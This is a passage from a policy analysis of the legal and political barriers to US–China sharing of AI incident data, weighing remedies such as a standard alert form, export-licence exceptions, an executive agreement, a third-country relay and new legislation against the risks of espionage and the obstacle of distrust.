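| BIS licence exception | BIS, in practice with the State, Defense and Energy Departments | Controlled technical details; cybersecurity tools for Chinese ministries | Military items, secrets, users' messages |
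| OFAC general licence | OFAC | Help for companies under sanctions | Items that need an export licence |
| Justice Department general licence | The Justice Department and three others | Bulk logs for a company's own staff in China | Users' messages |
| Advance Wolf certification | OSTP, after consulting the FBI | Routine contact by OSTP staff | Anything that carries a security risk |
| Chinese approval office on call | The State Council or the ministries concerned | Chinese logs for American agencies | State secrets, and whatever the office refuses |
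| Executive agreement | Both presidents | Transfers that either country's rules allow under an international agreement | Whatever a statute forbids |
| Intermediary | Both governments and the host | Contact by OSTP staff; delivery when the two governments aren't talking | Items that need an export licence |
| New legislation | Congress, or the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Users' messages; an emergency exception to China's approval rule | Secrets |

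### Steps that officials could take

#### A standard alert form

The cheapest remedy is a form with no room for controlled content. Lawyers in both countries would check its fields once, so that nobody had to check every message during an incident. It might ask for:

- the time of the discovery, and whether the incident is still going on
- the kind of system involved and what it is doing
- internet addresses, web domains and file fingerprints to look for
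- what the recipient should do, such as disconnect a server
- how sure the sender is, and a telephone number that somebody will answer

There should be no box for "further details", because sooner or later somebody would type a description of an unrepaired flaw into it.

The form would mostly help the recipient, because a night-shift worker at a cloud company is more likely to act on a document she recognises than on an email from a stranger. It would not legalise anything that is unlawful today. The two governments would have to decide when to use it. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would settle much of that question.

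Unofficial groups could write the first draft without committing either government. R. David Edelman, whom Ryan Hass interviewed for Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security.

#### A BIS licence exception for incident data

BIS could write an exception that lets Americans send controlled technical details to the people responsible for stopping an AI incident without a review, which takes about 40 days on average. The exception could also cover the cybersecurity tools that License Exception ACE does not let Americans send to China's ministries or its national incident team.

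The exception would be of little use unless it expressly covered organisations on the Entity List. BIS took five years to get its exception for technical standards right, partly because early versions left out some listed organisations. The new exception would presumably still exclude model weights and instructions for making advanced chips.

The hardest problem is abuse, since a Chinese company could exaggerate or even stage an incident and then ask an American developer how its model works. BIS could limit the exception to incidents that both governments had logged through the incident channel, and require senders to report what they sent within two days. Logging an incident would take some hours, but far fewer than applying for a licence.

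The 2018 export control act exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment on new rules, so it could finish this one in weeks if the other departments agreed, which they may not. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the September talks on incident alerts. Some officials might see any looser export rule as a way of reopening that subject. Even with the exception in place, BIS could override it for a particular company with an "is informed" letter.

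A much smaller step would be to correct the cybersecurity guidance. If BIS thinks its rules allow know-how for handling an incident to go to Chinese government recipients without a licence, it could say so in one sentence, without making a new rule.

#### General licences from OFAC and the Justice Department

OFAC could issue a standing licence allowing Americans to warn a blocked company about an AI incident and help it shut the system down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could order this because OFAC is part of his department. Few incidents will involve a blocked company, so the main argument for the licence is that it would be easy to write.

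The Justice Department could issue a general licence under its bulk data rule only if three other departments agreed. The licence would add little for transfers made without payment, most of which already fall outside the rule. It would mainly help a company whose own engineers or contractors in China need to read large logs. It could not override the Stored Communications Act.

#### A Wolf certification made in advance

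OSTP can't give Congress 30 days' notice of an accident, but it could certify a standing programme in advance, covering monthly test calls and any alerts its staff exchange on the agreed form. NASA did something similar for the Moon rocks when it certified a group of researchers before it knew who they would be.

The form would make the certification easier to sign, because an official can more honestly certify "no risk" to national security for a list of fixed fields than for an open-ended conversation. The certification would not cover weeks of comparing logs. A sceptical member of Congress could object that OSTP can't list the time and place of an unplanned alert in advance. OSTP might also have to certify the programme again every year, because the clause is part of a yearly spending act.

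#### A Chinese approval office on call

China's Data Security Law does not name the authority that approves transfers to foreign law-enforcement bodies, so the State Council could name one without amending the law. That authority would need staff on duty overnight, a deadline measured in hours, and the power to decide on behalf of the other regulators. Otherwise a company could get approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China and still have to wait for the Ministry of Justice.

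A private AI developer already has to report a serious incident to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within four hours. The CAC could start by adding a box to that report where the company can ask permission to send the same information to a named American agency.

China's ban on telling most foreigners about undisclosed software flaws would remain. Because ministries wrote the ban, they could add an exception for fellow victims without new legislation.

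Beijing can make such approvals work when it wants to, as it did for the audit papers in 2022. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of results from the September summit includes several recent drug cases that Chinese and American law-enforcement agencies solved together, with dozens of arrests. The investigators must have exchanged some information. But both governments badly wanted results in those cases, and an office on call might do very little when Beijing lacked that motivation.

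### What the two presidents could agree

#### A binding agreement on incident data

The September understanding is only political. A binding executive agreement, which a president can make without the Senate, would give both countries a basis for using several existing legal provisions. Article 36 of China's DSL refers to the country's treaties and agreements, and the PIPL lets exporters of personal data follow the conditions in an international agreement. US officials would have firmer grounds for using License Exception GOV and the bulk data rule's exemption for international agreements.

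The agreement's rank in Chinese law would affect whether it could override Chinese limits on sharing data. In China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), the lawyer Mark Cohen argues that the science agreement ranks below Chinese statutes and State Council regulations, and so can't override either. He thinks the science ministry negotiated it, and notes that a ministry's approval is often much easier to get than the State Council's. American negotiators in a hurry would be tempted to settle for a ministry's approval again.

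An agreement that conflicts with a Chinese statute needs ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, so the simplest solution is to avoid a conflict. The agreement could name the Chinese approval office and commit it to answering within a set time, such as six hours, which Article 36 already allows.

Someone should also compare the English and Chinese versions. Cohen found that the English text of the science agreement makes it subject to each country's "laws and regulations," while the Chinese text uses a word for lower-ranking rules. He worries that a minor Chinese rule could therefore undo part of the agreement. The two governments' texts already differ in their names for AI.

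#### The Science and Technology Agreement

The US–China Science and Technology Agreement shows that a standing agreement can leave a lot out. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and about 30 agency protocols and 40 further agreements accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). It was due to lapse in August 2023. After 16 months of short extensions, a lapse and negotiations, the two governments renewed it on 13 December 2024. The renewal runs for five years from August 2024, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*.

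The renewed agreement covers only basic research between governments. A State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The department also mentioned tsunami warnings and influenza data. The agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. American and Chinese agencies therefore cannot use it to improve warnings about runaway AI agents.

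Earlier versions of the agreement also encouraged cooperation between universities and laboratories. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* explains that the United States wanted this part removed. The provision is relevant to AI incident data because most of that data would be held outside government.

Amending the agreement to add AI incidents would be a poor choice. OSTP is the agreement's American executive agent, so the Wolf Amendment would apply to much of the work. Each proposed project also goes through a State Department review and then a wider review led by the White House. A separate agreement run by the Treasury would avoid both the Wolf Amendment and these reviews.

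Two of the agreement's newer provisions are worth copying. One is an annex on exchanging government data on reciprocal terms, which CSIS describes as a step towards dealing with the difficulties that the DSL has caused. The other says that neither country should arbitrarily detain people involved in joint work or stop them from leaving. A similar promise for engineers who send a warning in good faith would address one of their most reasonable fears, although "arbitrarily" leaves the authorities a lot of discretion.

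A standing agreement can't make a reluctant partner share. The science agreement was in force when, according to the Congressional Research Service, China reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines and, in 2019, cut off access to US-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan.

#### An international body or a third country

If Singapore agreed to relay alerts between the two sides, OSTP staff could take part more easily, because the Wolf Amendment does not cover genuinely multilateral work. The arrangement might also keep working if Washington and Beijing stopped communicating directly.

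Routing data through Singapore would do little about the other laws. American export controls also apply to items sent on from Singapore to China, so a file that needs a licence to go directly to Beijing would still need one. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, suspended the company's membership. A Chinese company would have similar trouble under Chinese law if it sent logs to Singapore knowing that the FBI would get them.

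The best precedent is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The United States and China both joined. If an accident could spread radiation across borders, the country where it happened must tell the states at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention calls for a short list of facts, such as the time, place and nature of the accident, and doesn't require anyone to hand over reactor designs.

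No comparable agency exists for AI. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a neutral body to set safety standards for models, which might later relay alerts too. American officials who object to anything resembling global governance would probably resist it, and Beijing would probably prefer the United Nations. Relaying alerts through a third country is easier to arrange, but it adds another place where secrets can leak.

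### What only legislatures could change

Congress would have to amend the Stored Communications Act before an American company could send users' messages directly to a Chinese ministry in an emergency. Few members would want to defend that vote, and the route through the FBI already works. An urgent-warning exception to the Wolf Amendment would be a more realistic request, and Congress could include it in the next full-year spending act.

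Continued talks have drawn some interest in Congress. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities "any more than we do".

China's legislature could add an exception for danger to life to the approval rules in the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. This would be better than an on-call approval office because sharing would not depend on reaching an official, but the Chinese government would give up a control it evidently values.

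### The argument that sharing reveals too much

Many American officials regard the barriers as a sensible response to espionage. The House Select Committee on China took that view in 2026 of NASA-supported research with Chinese institutions. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, complained in 2024 that decades of scientific cooperation had given China a huge amount of American expertise.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, favour some cooperation but describe its dangers. Joint safety work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also reveal other secrets, since two countries can hardly model how AI might attack their infrastructure without describing that infrastructure. A partner could also plant a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in anything the two sides build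 together.

In May, Bessent said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If the American lead is what makes talks possible, the US has a strong reason not to share information that would narrow it.

Chinese officials have similar worries. MacCarthy reports that they told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States watch what users did. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety discussions give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may have noticed this argument, which gives them as good a reason to say very little as it gives Washington to talk.

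How far the espionage argument holds depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of incident data | What it could give away | A safer substitute | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare warning | That the sender has noticed the incident | None needed | Distrust |
| 2. Network indicators | Which attacks the sender can detect | A shorter list | Distrust |
| 3. Logs and transcripts | Private messages, network layouts | Login times and internet addresses | Law |
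| 4. Unrepaired flaws | A way into other people's systems | Advice to disconnect the product | Distrust in the US, law in China |
| 5. Technical details of the model | Capabilities and training methods | A short account of the failure and how to stop it | Both |
| 6. Model weights | The whole model | A file fingerprint | Both |
| 7. Intelligence on who is responsible | Sources and methods | A version that hides the source | Secrecy and distrust |

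The argument is strong for flaws, technical details, model weights and intelligence, but weak for a warning or a list of addresses. Asking for help does reveal what a defender can detect, but the attacker usually learns that anyway once the defender blocks him.

### Topics that carry little risk

People who favour limited exchanges think the two countries can leave out the sensitive parts. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. An alert form would similarly limit what incident data the two countries share.

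Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety and judged two of them less risky for rivals:

- Verification means checking claims that somebody has already made about a system, such as how much computing power a training run used. It should reveal little that is new, although inspectors in a data centre might see more than they were supposed to.
- Shared protocols write down what both sides already know. They include a common definition of an AI incident, and rules on what to report to whom.

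They consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder. Computing power that one country lends for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models, and testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon involves national security secrets.

This ranking doesn't quite match the governments' plans. Bessent's plan to exchange model-testing practices, which ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also describes, falls in one of the harder areas. The difficulty depends largely on what he means by "practices". A description of how a laboratory organises its tests is close to a protocol, but the test questions and results would be harder to share. MacCarthy also suggests starting with risks and test methods, without expecting any agreement at first.

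*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages to find subjects on which the two countries already agree. It found strong overlap on the need for AI systems to be transparent to users, and at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Reliability was among the other promising subjects.

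The privacy result is consistent with the legal barriers, since logs full of personal data are among the hardest things to send in either direction. The study is a little dated because it uses documents collected in April 2024, including a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Agreement about a risk in these documents also doesn't show that either government would tell the other when a related incident occurred.

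### Distrust as the main obstacle

New permissions would mostly go unused if distrust is the main obstacle to sharing. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". She was not discussing legal barriers, but her argument implies that removing them would change little. Other analysts in the article also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon.

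Chinese evidence also supports this view. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. An official who believes that will be reluctant to approve the export of a log, however good the procedure.

The view fits governments better than it fits companies and researchers. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and has stayed ahead since, even when relations between the two governments were very bad. Scientists evidently share a good deal when the law lets them. A hospital under attack can want a Chinese cloud company's logs without trusting Beijing, and the company may be quite willing to send them. In that case, the approval rule stops it.

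Legal reform would probably achieve little if the two presidents were openly hostile, but a fair amount if they were only wary, as they seem to be now. Thorbecke suggests aiming for visibility rather than trust, so that each side knows what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Monthly test calls would be a practical way to start one.

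Clear rules could also reduce distrust a little. If China takes three weeks to release a log today, American officials can't tell whether a ministry is hiding something or a lawyer is waiting for an answer. With a published deadline of six hours, the officials could tell the same day.
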